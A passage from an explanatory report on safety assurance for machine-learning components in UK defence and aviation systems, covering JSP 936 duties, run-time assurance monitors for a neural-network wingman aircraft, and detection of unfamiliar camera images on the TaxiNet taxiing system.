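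A third reading, which makes more sense of the paragraph, is that the team shows the outcome stays safe whatever the classifier computes, so it needs no list of inputs. If a position cannot leave the drone without an analyst's approval, an unforeseen object can put a wrong label on a screen but cannot cause a shot by itself. Engineers then test the bound required by paragraph 75, which they can check much more thoroughly than the classifier. However, the analyst may approve the wrong label. This reading also helps less where a learned output has to take effect at once, as in flight control, unless a trusted controller can step in.

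The two paragraphs also draw their boundaries in different places, since paragraph 78 refers to the "intended design" and paragraph 171 to the ODD. Paragraph 171 does not apply to the combine harvester, because the drone meets it inside its ODD, but paragraph 78 does, because developers should expect harvesters on farmland. Paragraph 170 requires tests on "realistic edge cases" inside the ODD, but a team could fairly argue that nobody would have thought of a carnival float on a trailer. For such objects, the remaining protections are the bounds and performance monitoring.

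### The Military Aviation Authority's notice

The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment*, a five-page notice issued on 10 October 2025, is guidance and adds no new requirements. It covers safety-related AI that influences an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. The authority regards AI as similar in principle to any other way of developing a system, in that developers need enough evidence of the right type to assure the result.

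That evidence is hard to obtain. Engineers normally break a broad requirement for flight software into detailed ones, then trace each detailed requirement to the code and tests that satisfy it. JSP 936 acknowledges that with machine learning this tracing is often impossible at the detailed level. For instance, no line in a neural network corresponds to "ignore the shadow beside the vehicle". The authority considers it impossible at present to prescribe a solution "without architectural mitigation", meaning protection built into the system around the learned part.

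For certified aircraft, it recommends that early projects use well-suited training methods, such as supervised learning on large, high-quality datasets, and then keep the model fixed within a defined ODD. Designers can also reduce the AI's criticality, so that less depends on its being right. One way is to add safety monitors "developed using traditional techniques" that bound the behaviour of the whole system. Engineers can trace requirements through such a monitor but not through the network it constrains. A height monitor, for example, can stop a drone from descending below 100 metres without any information about why the network commanded the descent.

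The authority expects systems that adapt in use to bring significant certification challenges whenever they perform safety-related functions. On uncrewed aircraft that do not go through certification, it expects such a system to leave an "assurance deficit", a gap between the evidence available and the evidence needed. The gap may require restrictions on how the aircraft operates or technical protection, such as a safety-net design, a manual override or a kill switch, though a kill switch on the ground needs a working link to the aircraft.

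The authority considers it infeasible to test AI in all foreseeable operating conditions, and it wants developers to acknowledge that anomalous behaviour may occur and to mitigate it. It also asks for continued monitoring for evidence that the system is unsafe, much as Dstl advises developers to seek out negative evidence. For more detailed methods, it refers applicants to outside guidance, including the Safety-Critical Systems Club's objectives and the University of York's AMLAS method.

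### A reconnaissance drone over snow

Suppose all the training photographs for the reconnaissance drone date from May to September. In December, heavy snow falls overnight and the next day is clear. The drone flies at 200 metres with 15 kilometres of visibility, so it is within its numerical limits. But snow hides the vehicles' colours and rounds off their outlines, and the classifier's accuracy drops from 92% to 55% (both figures are invented). The confidence percentages it gives for individual labels may still be high.

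JSP 936 defines the approved ODD as the environment in which the AI has demonstrated acceptable performance, and the team has no results for snow. The drone's ODD nevertheless includes "temperate farmland", where it can snow, so on a literal reading the drone is still inside its ODD and paragraph 171 does not apply. The team must therefore either collect evidence on snow or exclude snow explicitly. If it excludes snow, the project would have to show roughly the following.

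| Duty in JSP 936 | Force | What the drone project would show |
|---|---|---|
| Define the approved ODD and communicate it (75, 177) | Must | The ODD sets a limit on snow cover, and the operators know it |
| Bound the system's behaviour (75) | Must | No position reaches the artillery unit without an analyst's approval |
| Respond to expected inputs outside the design (78) | Must | In filmed snow scenes, the drone keeps flying and filming but stops labelling, and alerts the analyst |
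| Test boundaries and edge cases (170) | Must | Results for thin, patchy and melting snow |
| Behave safely outside the ODD (171) | Must | The approval step also holds for scenes the designers did not plan for, such as flooded fields |
| Monitor the environment (179) | Must | A snow check before take-off and at a stated interval in flight |
| Monitor performance (180) | Must | Analysts check a sample of labels, with a stated error rate at which labelling stops |
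| Remove a misbehaving system from use (91) | Must | A named officer can withdraw the classifier from every drone until a review |
| Assure behaviour under expected adversarial action (209) | Must | Tests with white sheets that could hide vehicles or trigger the snow monitor |
| Train for reversion (129) | "Essential" | Analysts have practised labelling snow footage unaided at a normal workload |
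| Collect verification data separately where possible (160) | Should | Snow footage from places and days that the developers did not use for training |

A conventional program could serve as the snow monitor by measuring how much of the image is white and comparing this with the air temperature. It would raise false alarms over greenhouses on a cold day and miss dirty snow beside a road. It also wouldn't react to the flooded fields, so the approval step has to work without the monitor.

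The aviation notice may not apply to this drone if the classifier only labels images, because it then does not influence the flight path. The Military Aviation Authority does suggest that the notice's principles may be useful more widely. If the drone automatically circles anything labelled "military truck", the classifier does influence the flight path, and the project would need to show that a wrong label could not steer the drone into a hillside or out of its permitted area. A conventional monitor on position and height could prevent both without detecting snow.

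The team will probably want the classifier to work in winter eventually, and can film vehicles in snow, retrain the network and release a new fixed version. JSP 936 then requires tests of both new and existing behaviour, because a network retrained on snow may get worse at summer scenes, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Such updates may become more frequent. An agreement signed in August 2026 will let Britain train its military AI on battlefield data from Ukraine, according to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026).

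A drone that retrained itself in flight would be much harder to assure. Over snow, it might learn from its own wrong labels as if they were correct. JSP 936 does not prohibit retraining in flight, but it requires procedures that keep the system's behaviour acceptable through every modification.

### Monitoring rates and acceptable misses

Neither document gives a number for how often to monitor or how many events a monitor may miss. JSP 936 requires monitoring at an "appropriate" rate, and the project has to decide what that means. If the drone labels ten vehicles a minute and flies from bare fields across the snow line, it could label up to 300 vehicles between checks made every 30 minutes. At 55% accuracy, about 135 of those labels would be wrong. With a check every ten seconds, it would label at most two vehicles before the next check.

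Performance monitoring involves a trade-off between speed and reliability. An analyst might check one label in ten and stop the classifier if at least 5 out of 20 checked labels are wrong. Assuming that errors are independent and the analyst is always right, this rule has about a 2% chance of a false alarm at the normal accuracy of 92%, and about a 2% chance of missing the drop to 55%. But the 20 checks take 20 minutes, during which the drone applies 200 labels. A rule of at least two errors in five checks takes only five minutes, but it misses the drop about 26% of the time and raises a false alarm about 5% of the time. JSP 936 permits either rule if the risk owner accepts it.

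The closest the rules come to a general standard is a comparison between the AI and whatever it replaces. JSP 936 allows projects to argue that the risk is no greater than before, and the aviation notice includes a version of this idea. For example, if human analysts correctly identify only 70% of vehicles in snow, a project could defend a classifier that does equally well. This comparison can mislead, because analysts make varied mistakes, while every drone with the same classifier will tend to make the same mistake.

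Civilian rules have a similar gap. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) examined 37 UK and EU documents on the assurance of AI in public services and found that they call for testing and oversight but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to providers and public bodies. Some freedom is sensible because no single miss rate would suit both a flight controller and a tool for sorting job applications. But two British projects could fly the same classifier over the same snow with very different thresholds and both comply with JSP 936.

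### Implementation since 2024

These judgements require qualified people, and the ministry does not have enough of them. After JSP 936 came out, each of its component organisations, such as the Army and the Royal Air Force, nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer. These officers make sure their organisations have processes for assurance and for reporting problems upwards, but they do not test or certify systems. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises their first statements and describes implementation as at a "formative stage". All the statements listed the supply of suitably qualified and experienced staff as the most significant challenge.

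The report also acknowledges that turning high-level policy into guidance for particular uses "remains an ongoing task". The drone team could therefore have to work out a snow threshold with little help. The report is more positive about governance, which it says matches the level of AI activity across the ministry. However, this is a self-assessment based on statements from the ministry's own organisations, and it does not say how many systems meet JSP 936.

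PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, an aggregator's summary, describes a 2026 review of JSP 936 by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow. They identified eight areas of difficulty, including the adequacy of evidence and the interaction between people and AI. They concluded that the policy provides a foundation but needs better methods, guidance and organisational capability to work in practice. Meanwhile, the pressure to move quickly has grown. In June 2026 the defence secretary and senior leaders wrote to staff about the importance of adopting AI faster than adversaries (Ministry of Defence, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence*, 2026).

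The Defence AI Centre, which gives technical direction on AI within the ministry, has published an AI Practitioner's Handbook that gives suppliers more practical help. According to Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, an article for the law firm Burges Salmon, the handbook treats assurance as a repeated cycle and sets out the evidence and escalation routes for each stage. It includes templates for "model cards", short documents that record a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations, and recommends "system cards" for the wider system. For example, a new unit could learn from the model card for the drone's classifier that all the training images were taken in summer. The handbook's section on law, ethics and governance was still unfinished when Whittaker wrote.

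Purchased AI must meet the same standards as AI developed inside the ministry, as the defence minister Luke Pollard confirmed in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025). Contracts may not yet make that easy. *Laying the Groundwork* reports a pressing need for more consistent contract terms, and CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) argues that recent reforms have sped up buying but have not addressed the features specific to AI. For example, if the drone contract does not give the ministry access to the training data, the ministry may struggle to find out why the classifier fails in snow.

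A War on the Rocks commentary has called for mandatory testing and more openness about implementation. JSP 936 already requires ministry teams to test, but only as internal policy, and outsiders can rarely see the results. The call for openness therefore seems stronger than the call for mandatory testing.

The ministry promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026. No new version appears to have come out by early December. The policy database AGORA listed version 1.1 as the enacted text in April 2026, in its entry *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)*, and The Cove, an Australian Army website, still cited that version in July. Both sources predate the deadline, and the ministry may have completed a review without changing the text or published a revision that has attracted little notice.

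## Neural networks in flight with a conventional backup controller

The Military Aviation Authority recommends building conventional protection around a learned function. One way to do this is run-time assurance, in which a trusted monitor can override an untrusted controller. Engineers can then concentrate their proofs and tests on the monitor, which is much simpler than a neural network.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applies this method to a neural network that flies a wingman aircraft into formation with its leader. The US Air Force Research Laboratory led the work. The analysis aimed to find the safety requirements before anyone built the system, so it covers a hypothetical flight test, nicknamed Have Leash, and contains no flight results.

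### The wingman and the layers around it

The wingman starts some distance from a crewed lead aircraft and has to "rejoin", which means moving to a set position behind and to one side of it. The network learns to do this by reinforcement learning, receiving rewards or penalties over thousands to millions of simulated interactions. The wingman would be either the X-62A VISTA (a modified F-16) or a Learjet. Both carry a safety pilot and can run experimental control software.

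The network produces commands for pitch, roll, yaw and speed. These go first to a run-time assurance filter, which enforces a minimum distance from the lead aircraft and a geofence, the boundary of the permitted airspace. If a command satisfies both limits, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise it sends the closest command that does.

An envelope protection monitor checks other quantities, such as airspeed, sideslip and angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). The test aircraft flies in a restricted range well inside what it can withstand. If it leaves that range, the monitor turns off the experimental system and gives control to the safety pilot, who still has room to recover. The pilot can also take over at any time. A control selector, essentially a switch, determines whether the filter's commands or the pilot's reach the aircraft.

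The pilot alone must guard against some dangers. Within 500 feet (about 150 metres) of the lead, for example, the wingman should keep its nose at least 50 feet behind the lead's tail. It should also avoid the lead's jet wash, the disturbed air behind the engine. Crossing jet wash quickly may be harmless, but staying in it can cause a loss of control. The engineers therefore treat both rules as "soft" constraints. They penalise violations during training, but the filter does not enforce the rules in flight, and the analysis requires that the pilot know this.

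### Hazards and requirements

The analysis lists six hazards:

- The aircraft comes too close to another aircraft or to terrain.
- It loses control.
- It leaves the permitted airspace.
- It manoeuvres violently enough to injure the pilot or damage the structure.
- It loses the recorded test data.
- It fails to carry out the planned test.

The method behind the analysis, systems theoretic process analysis, looks for unsafe commands as well as broken parts. For each signal between components, the analysts considered what would happen if it came in the wrong situation, never came, came too early or late, or lasted too long or too short a time. They then wrote a requirement for each dangerous case. Some of the results for the filter and the selector are:

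| What goes wrong | Required response |
|---|---|
| The network sends no command | The filter uses the network's last command in its calculation, or assumes that the current manoeuvre continues |
| A position report is implausible | The filter compares reports with recent history and the aircraft's limits, and alerts the pilot that it has failed |
| The filter calculates too slowly | Designers must ensure that it finishes within part of each control cycle |
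| The filter cannot find a safe command | The filter alerts the pilot |
| The selector receives nothing from the filter | The selector switches to the pilot |
| The selector itself has a fault | The selector defaults to the pilot |
| The crew turn the filter back on when the aircraft is already too close | The interface checks the distance first and warns them |

The last command might have been a turn towards the lead aircraft, so the first response is acceptable only because the filter still checks that command against the current positions and corrects it if necessary.

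The filter must also work throughout the range that the envelope monitor allows. If the filter could handle an angle of attack of only up to 10 degrees and the monitor allowed up to 15, the aircraft could fly at 12 degrees with no working collision protection and no handover to the pilot.

Most of the responses in the table rely on the safety pilot. That is sensible for a first flight test, but an uncrewed wingman would need an automatic replacement for each one. Hobbs and colleagues describe the requirements as early research and acknowledge that writing a contingency plan for every scenario is a substantial task.

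### Why an aircraft inside its limits may already be unrecoverable

A monitor that acts only when the wingman reaches the minimum distance will act too late, because an aircraft cannot instantly stop closing the gap. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) therefore distinguishes two sets of states, where a state x includes both positions and velocities.

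The constraint set contains every state that respects the limits now. For a wingman that must stay 30 metres from its leader, this means:

φ(x) = distance between the aircraft − 30 m ≥ 0

The safe set is the part of the constraint set from which the aircraft can stay within the limits indefinitely, using its available controls. Mathematicians call such a set "forward invariant" because an aircraft that starts in it stays in it. A wingman 31 metres away and closing at 30 m/s is in the constraint set but not in the safe set.

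For an aircraft closing in a straight line, the boundary of the safe set follows from the formula for braking distance. Let d be the measured distance to the separation limit, v the closing speed, t the delay before braking starts, a the braking deceleration and e the largest sensing error. The safety margin is:

h = d − vt − v²/(2a) − e

The state is safe while h is zero or more. In an invented example, the wingman closes at 30 m/s, braking starts after 0.5 seconds, and the closing speed then falls by 3 m/s every second. The wingman covers 15 metres during the delay and 150 metres while braking, a total of 165 metres. If the sensor can overstate the distance by 20 metres, the backup must take over when the measured distance falls to 185 metres.

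If the backup takes over only at a true distance of 100 metres, the wingman is still outside the separation limit. But it will cross the limit at almost 20 m/s, and if it is heading straight for the lead aircraft, it will hit it 30 metres later at more than 14 m/s. No controller with the same brakes could prevent this. The required distance also rises steeply with speed, and at 60 m/s it would be 630 metres, before any allowance for sensing error.

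### Explicit and implicit monitors

An explicit monitor uses a formula for the safe set, such as the one for h, which engineers work out before the flight. The onboard computer only has to insert the current measurements and check the sign of the result. But a real aircraft also turns, climbs and rolls, and a usable formula that covers all these motions is hard to find. Engineers often have to use a smaller set that they can prove safe, so the monitor also intervenes in some states that are not dangerous.

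An implicit monitor runs a simulation during the flight instead. In a basic version, the onboard computer repeats these steps several times a second:

1. Predict the state that the network's next command would produce.
2. From that state, simulate the backup manoeuvre.
3. Check that the simulated path stays within the limits and ends in a pattern already known to be safe.
4. If it does, pass the network's command. If not, use the backup.

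The safe pattern for a ground vehicle might be a parked position. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop, so its safe pattern might be a circle in clear airspace, which it can repeat for as long as its fuel lasts. A simulation of a few seconds can therefore support a claim about a much longer period. However, small errors in the model or the measurements matter more as the simulated path gets longer.

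The monitor has to simulate the backup controller, because simulating the network can trigger the alarm too late. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) criticises a popular design that predicts the untrusted controller's path over a fixed period and switches to the backup if that path becomes unsafe. With a three-second prediction, a wingman closing steadily at 30 m/s would trigger the alarm 90 metres from the limit, but it needs 165 metres to avoid crossing it. A 5.5-second prediction would be just enough at that speed, but at 40 m/s the wingman needs about 287 metres, or more than 7 seconds.

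Miller and colleagues also show that switching at the boundary of the recoverable states is safe but sometimes stops the untrusted controller when it could have continued safely. They instead train the switching rule by reinforcement learning, adjusting the rewards so that an optimal rule with a non-negative total reward is also safe. They report significantly more use of the untrusted controller in most of their simulated scenarios. The drawback for a military aircraft is that this method puts a trained component into the part of the design that is supposed to be trusted.

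### Switching to a backup or correcting the command

A design called Simplex switches completely from the untrusted controller to a backup. In the wingman example, the network's commands would pass unchanged until the safety margin ran out, and a conventional controller would then brake as hard as the design allows. Engineers have to decide when the network gets control back. If that happens as soon as the aircraft is safe again, the network may immediately fly back to the boundary, and control may alternate rapidly between the two controllers, which wears out the actuators that move the control surfaces. A "latched" design avoids this by keeping the backup in control until a set condition is met, such as a clear path ahead.

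The wingman's filter uses the other main approach, active set invariance filtering. At each step, it solves a small optimisation problem:

choose the command u that minimises ‖u − u_des‖², subject to ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

Here u_des is the network's command, h is again the safety margin, and ḣ is its rate of change. The function α is zero when the margin is zero and grows with it. The constraint therefore lets the margin shrink quickly when it is large, slowly when it is small, and not at all when it reaches zero. With several limits, such as a minimum distance and a geofence, the command has to satisfy one constraint for each.

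The same example shows the effect, leaving out the delay and the sensing error. The margin is then h = d − v²/6. Let u be the wingman's acceleration towards the lead, between −3 and +3 m/s², and set α(h) = 0.5h. The constraint becomes:

u ≤ 1.5h/v − 3

Suppose that the network commands an acceleration of +1 m/s² while the wingman closes at 30 m/s. The filter's output depends on the distance to the limit:

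| Distance to the limit | Margin h | Highest permitted acceleration | Command sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 m | 100 m | +2.0 m/s² | +1.0 m/s² |
| 200 m | 50 m | −0.5 m/s² | −0.5 m/s² |
| 160 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² | −2.5 m/s² |
| 150 m | 0 m | −3.0 m/s² | −3.0 m/s² |

A Simplex switch would allow +1 m/s² almost until the last row and then command −3 m/s². The filter brakes earlier and more gradually. Designers can change this by adjusting α. With α(h) = h, the filter would still pass the network's command at 200 metres and have to brake more sharply later.

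The optimisation may have no solution, for example if the only turn that avoids the lead aircraft would cross the geofence. With a single limit, engineers can often prove in advance that a safe command always exists, but this gets harder with each limit they add. The tutorial therefore recommends a backup controller even for designs that use a filter. In the wingman, the safety pilot serves as the backup.

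### The ASTM F3269 standard

In 2017, the standards body ASTM International published F3269, the first standard for run-time assurance in uncrewed aircraft. It follows the Simplex pattern. A "complex function", which engineers cannot fully verify, normally controls the aircraft. A safety monitor checks for approaching violations, and a switch can give control to one or more "recovery control functions".

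In the wingman, the network is the complex function, the envelope protection monitor is a safety monitor, the control selector is the switch, and the safety pilot is the recovery function. The filter is harder to assign to one of these roles because a single calculation both detects and corrects an unsafe command. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the 2021 version of the standard makes it possible to use such filters.

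An aircraft with several recovery functions also needs a rule for conflicts between them, such as when it is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence at the same time. One experimental design deals with the most urgent danger first, as a human pilot would, so it may avoid the ground but leave its permitted airspace. A single integrated function could search for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. Separate functions are easier to verify and replace one by one, although the logic that chooses between them needs more careful checking.

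### The cost of intervening too early

A larger safety margin is not always better. In the braking example, a wingman that measures 100 metres to the separation limit can close at no more than about 20 m/s if the designers allow for a sensing error of up to 20 metres. If they allow for an error of 50 metres, the maximum closing speed falls to about 16 m/s, and the rejoin takes longer.

A large allowance for sensing error can also make the task impossible. If the wingman's place in the formation is 15 metres outside the separation limit and the allowance is 20 metres, the margin there is negative even when the wingman has stopped closing, so the filter will never let it take up its position. The designers would then need a better sensor or a wider formation.

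Unnecessary interventions also affect the people on board. In the wingman test, each needless handover to the pilot ends a test run and contributes to the sixth hazard, failure to carry out the plan. Hobbs and colleagues leave designers to set acceptable rates of misses and false alarms later. The right balance depends on the system. Lift doors can be allowed to reopen needlessly many times a day, because passengers lose little time and a miss could injure someone, but a fighter pilot at low level has much more to lose from a false alarm.

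### Evidence from ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) provides operational evidence for a Simplex design, but its untrusted controller is a human pilot rather than a learned system. The backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. Auto GCAS predicts the path this manoeuvre would follow, compares it with stored terrain data, and starts the manoeuvre if the path comes too close to the ground.

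In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than 10 seconds. An instructor in another aircraft saw the dive and radioed the student three times to recover. Auto GCAS activated at about the time of the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At the average rate of the fall, it would have hit the ground about three seconds later. The instructor detected the danger quickly and made the right decision, but he could not control the student's aircraft.

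The designers also had data on when to intervene from a 1995 study, in which pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. From the results, the designers decided that an automatic recovery is nuisance-free if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. In the wingman example, 1.5 seconds at 30 m/s is 45 metres, so the 20-metre allowance for sensing error would meet the same standard. But pilots might choose a different figure for flying close to another aircraft.

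Surprisingly, the system's requirements put "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. The recovery must not start during landing or air-to-air refuelling, or when the aircraft is too slow to complete it. Pilots can interrupt it, choose a mode with smaller margins for low flying, or turn the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn it off.

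Auto GCAS shows that an automatic backup can save an aircraft when human supervision fails, but not how often a neural network would need one. Pilots rarely fly at the ground, whereas a badly trained network might repeat the same dangerous approach on every flight.

### Learned agents on the X-62A and in uncrewed aircraft

Neural networks have since flown the X-62A, one of the two aircraft considered for the wingman test. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced in April 2024 that its programme had made 21 test flights with learned agents between December 2022 and September 2023. The flights included mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board could switch the agents off, but did not need to during the dogfights.

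The 21 flights are evidence that learned controllers can fly a fighter in tests with safeguards, but they are weak evidence about rare failures. Even if no flight had needed a takeover, the true rate could still be as high as about 13% per flight at 95% confidence. That figure assumes that the flights were independent and alike, but the team changed the software repeatedly. It would also help to know how often automatic limits intervened, since a flight without a pilot takeover may still have depended on them.

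There is some physical evidence for the filter on a much smaller scale from the Robotarium, a laboratory that lets outside users upload their own code to control a group of small robots. A filter of the wingman's type prevents collisions, so nobody has to verify the code first. However, the planning model for these robots assumes the controller can set velocity directly, which largely removes the problem of braking distance. In 2022, Hobbs and colleagues still described the first test of such a filter on a full-scale aircraft as a goal.

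The US Air Force's first two uncrewed fighter prototypes, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025. The Air Force and the manufacturers appear to have published little about how these aircraft would limit a dangerous command from a learned controller, so outsiders can't easily judge whether they have anything like the wingman's filter. A design copied from the wingman analysis would lack its final layer, because these aircraft have no pilot on board. A remote operator could replace the pilot only with a working link and enough time to act.

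### What the guarantee depends on

If its assumptions hold and the filter passes only safe commands, run-time assurance keeps the aircraft within its limits whatever the network computes, even on out-of-distribution inputs. The proof does not depend on the network, so engineers don't have to repeat it after retraining. This fits well with the US directive, which requires both fast updates and renewed testing. Engineers still have to check how well the new network performs, since a worse one could trigger the filter constantly. The tutorial warns that run-time assurance adds cost, complexity and new ways to fail, and advises against it when a simple controller could do the job.

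The guarantee requires correct estimates of the aircraft's state. If the wingman closes at 33 m/s but its sensors indicate 30, it needs 198 metres and the monitor allows only 165. In the wingman design, the network, the filter and the envelope monitor all receive the same position reports, so one error can mislead all three. A plausibility check will catch a position that jumps by five kilometres but may miss one that drifts by a metre per second, which produces a 60-metre error within a minute. The safety pilot can notice such a drift by looking out of the window, the only fully separate source of information in the design. The test plan also assumes that no adversary interferes, but in war an enemy may cause such a drift deliberately. If a neural network estimates the position from camera images, the trusted monitor depends on a learned function that needs its own monitoring.

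The model of the vehicles must also be valid. The wingman analysis assumes that the lead aircraft flies a planned manoeuvre with limited deviations. If the lead slows by 1 m/s every second, the wingman's effective braking falls from 3 to 2 m/s², and it needs about 248 metres instead of 165. Engineers can allow for such effects by adding a disturbance w to the model and requiring safety for every value of w within a stated range. But someone has to choose the range, and an unexpected event may lie outside it. A wider range protects against more events but also causes more unnecessary interventions.

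The backup must also work and have enough time to act. If the safety pilot takes two seconds longer than an automatic controller to start braking, the wingman needs another 60 metres, so a distance that is safe for automatic braking may be too short for a handover to the pilot. The backup also uses the same engine and control surfaces as the network, so it cannot help much if these are damaged. Run-time assurance does not detect every kind of unexpected event by itself, and the analysis relies on the pilots and ground crew to notice conditions outside the test plan, such as unexpected weather, and end the test.

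Finally, the guarantee covers only hazards that engineers can write as limits on state variables such as distance, speed, height and position. Even a perfect filter would not stop the loitering munition from diving at the combine harvester, because the dive breaks no such limit. Adding a limit such as "attack only military vehicles" would require a reliable way to tell whether the object is a military vehicle, and the munition has only the classifier that mislabelled the harvester.

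## Detecting unfamiliar images on a camera-guided taxiing aircraft

When a neural network estimates an aircraft's position from camera images, the estimate can be badly wrong without the rest of the system, including a run-time assurance filter, detecting the error. Researchers have studied this problem on TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that helps an aircraft follow the painted centreline of a runway or taxiway. Some of the work on monitors was part of DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme. Taxiing is a fairly forgiving case, because the aircraft moves slowly and can stop. Most of the scores below date from 2020 to 2023 and come from simulators or stored images, so they do not show what the best current detectors can do.

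### The task and the conditions that upset it

TaxiNet receives images from a forward-facing camera on the aircraft's right wing and estimates two quantities from each one. The cross-track error is the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres, and the heading error is the angle in degrees between the aircraft's direction and the line. A conventional controller then calculates how far to steer. In *SAVER* (2024), a paper on a toolbox for checking neural networks, a Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 m/s uses this rule:

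steering angle = −0.74 × cross-track error − 0.44 × heading error

If the aircraft is 5 metres off the line and pointing 10 degrees away from it, the rule gives a correction of about 8 degrees. If the network instead wrongly estimates zero for both errors, the controller, still working correctly, steers straight on and the aircraft continues towards the edge.

Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes how a team at Berkeley tested this in a flight simulator, varying the starting position and using six kinds of cloud, from clear to stormy. In some runs the aircraft started up to 8 metres off the line and had ten seconds to get within 1.5 metres. The *SAVER* test added random noise to every pixel instead. When the aircraft started 5 metres off the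 line, it had less than a 90% chance of being within a metre of it after 100 metres.

A small part of the image can also cause trouble. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) lists hidden or obscured centreline markings among the things that could make a camera-guided taxiing aircraft leave the side of the runway.

In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) trained their own network for the same task on 40,000 simulated images, all from clear mornings. They then simulated 20 runs that started in clear weather, with rain beginning after 20 seconds. The network's estimates degraded as soon as the rain began, and the aircraft ran off the runway every time.

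### Reconstruction error and feature distance

A monitor for unfamiliar images needs a score that rises as an image departs from the training data. One family of detectors uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from the list. It has practised only on training images, so it usually rebuilds similar images well and others badly. The score is the reconstruction error:

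score = Σ (original pixel − rebuilt pixel)²

This method needs no examples of unfamiliar images. Engineers also built a related monitor into a prototype taxiing system. This monitor scores the compressed numbers instead of the rebuilt picture and, according to *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020), ran in real time with moderate extra computing.

Reconstruction error weights all pixels equally, so a dangerous change can score no higher than a harmless one. TaxiNet's images have 360 × 200 = 72,000 pixels. Suppose the centreline should cover 2% of them, or 1,440 pixels, but has worn away, and the autoencoder draws it in anyway. If each of those pixels is wrong by 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, their squared errors add 1,440 × 0.25 = 360 to the score. If the autoencoder also fails to reproduce a faint cloud shadow that changes half the image by 0.1, that adds another 36,000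 × 0.01 = 360. The missing line could send the aircraft off the runway, while the shadow may be harmless. In *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Koutsoukos proposes multiplying the error by a saliency map, which marks the parts of the image that most affect the network's output.

The other family measures distance in a network's internal features, the numbers it computes between the image and the final output. Engineers record these features for the training images and measure how far a new image's features lie from them. With two unrelated features, f₁ and f₂, a common formula is:

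distance² = [(f₁ − mean₁) / spread₁]² + [(f₂ − mean₂) / spread₂]²

Suppose the training images average 10 on the first feature with a spread of 2, and 5 on the second with a spread of 0.5. A new image with values of 12 and 7 has a squared distance of 1² + 4² = 17. Both values are 2 above average, but the second feature varies much less in training, so it contributes 16 of the 17. Koutsoukos describes a variant that trains a separate network to map all the training images close to one central point and uses the distance from that point.

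Feature distance can stay small when an image changes in ways that don't matter to the task, such as the colour of the grass. For the same reason, it can also stay small when the image contains an unfamiliar object. A network trained to tell trucks from cars, for example, might compute almost the same features for a combine harvester as for a truck.

Koutsoukos tested an autoencoder combined with the central-point method on Boeing's airport images. The training images showed aircraft and ground vehicles, and the detector had to flag people as an unknown class. It reached an area under the curve of about 0.85, meaning it would score a random image of a person as more unfamiliar than a random image of a known class about 85% of the time. The test covered only object recognition, so it doesn't show how well the detector would protect an aircraft following a centreline.

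### The conformal p-value

A raw score of 360 means little by itself. Conformal anomaly detection compares it with the scores of calibration images, which are familiar images that the developers kept out of training. Engineers can apply it to reconstruction error, feature distance or any other score. The result is a p-value:

p = (number of calibration scores at least as large as the new score + 1) / (n + 1)

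If n, the number of calibration scores, is 999 and 4 of those scores are at least as large as the new one, then p = (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. A monitor with a 1% threshold would raise an alarm.

The added ones count the new image as a member of the group. Koutsoukos's slides omit them, which makes almost no difference in this example. But if no calibration score were as large as the new image's score, the formula without the added ones would give p = 0, which would imply that a familiar image could never score so high. With them, p would be 0.001.

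The p-value estimates how often a familiar image would score at least this high, which is different from the probability that the image is familiar. A 1% threshold therefore limits false alarms to about 1% of familiar images, but it does not limit misses. A detector that gave every image a random score would also have a 1% false-alarm rate, and it would miss 99% of unfamiliar images.

### Why video frames strain the guarantee

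The limit on false alarms depends on exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of the calibration images and a new familiar image is equally likely, as with cards in a shuffled pack. The new image's score is then equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000, so it has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten.

At 5 m/s and 10 frames a second, the aircraft moves half a metre between frames, so each image closely resembles the last. A wet patch that raises one frame's score will probably raise the next dozen too. A set of 999 consecutive frames covers only 100 seconds of one taxi run, in one afternoon's light. A p-value based on those frames measures how closely a new image resembles that afternoon's images, so an ordinary morning could trigger repeated false alarms.

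If developers draw the calibration frames from many runs in different conditions, the average false-alarm rate may be close to 1%, but the alarms will still cluster, with none in most runs and hundreds in a few. Koutsoukos argues that a short window of frames can count as exchangeable if the camera takes pictures much faster than the scene changes, so that the frames differ mainly by random noise. That condition is easier to accept for a taxiing aircraft than for a drone flying low and fast.

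### False alarms at ten frames a second

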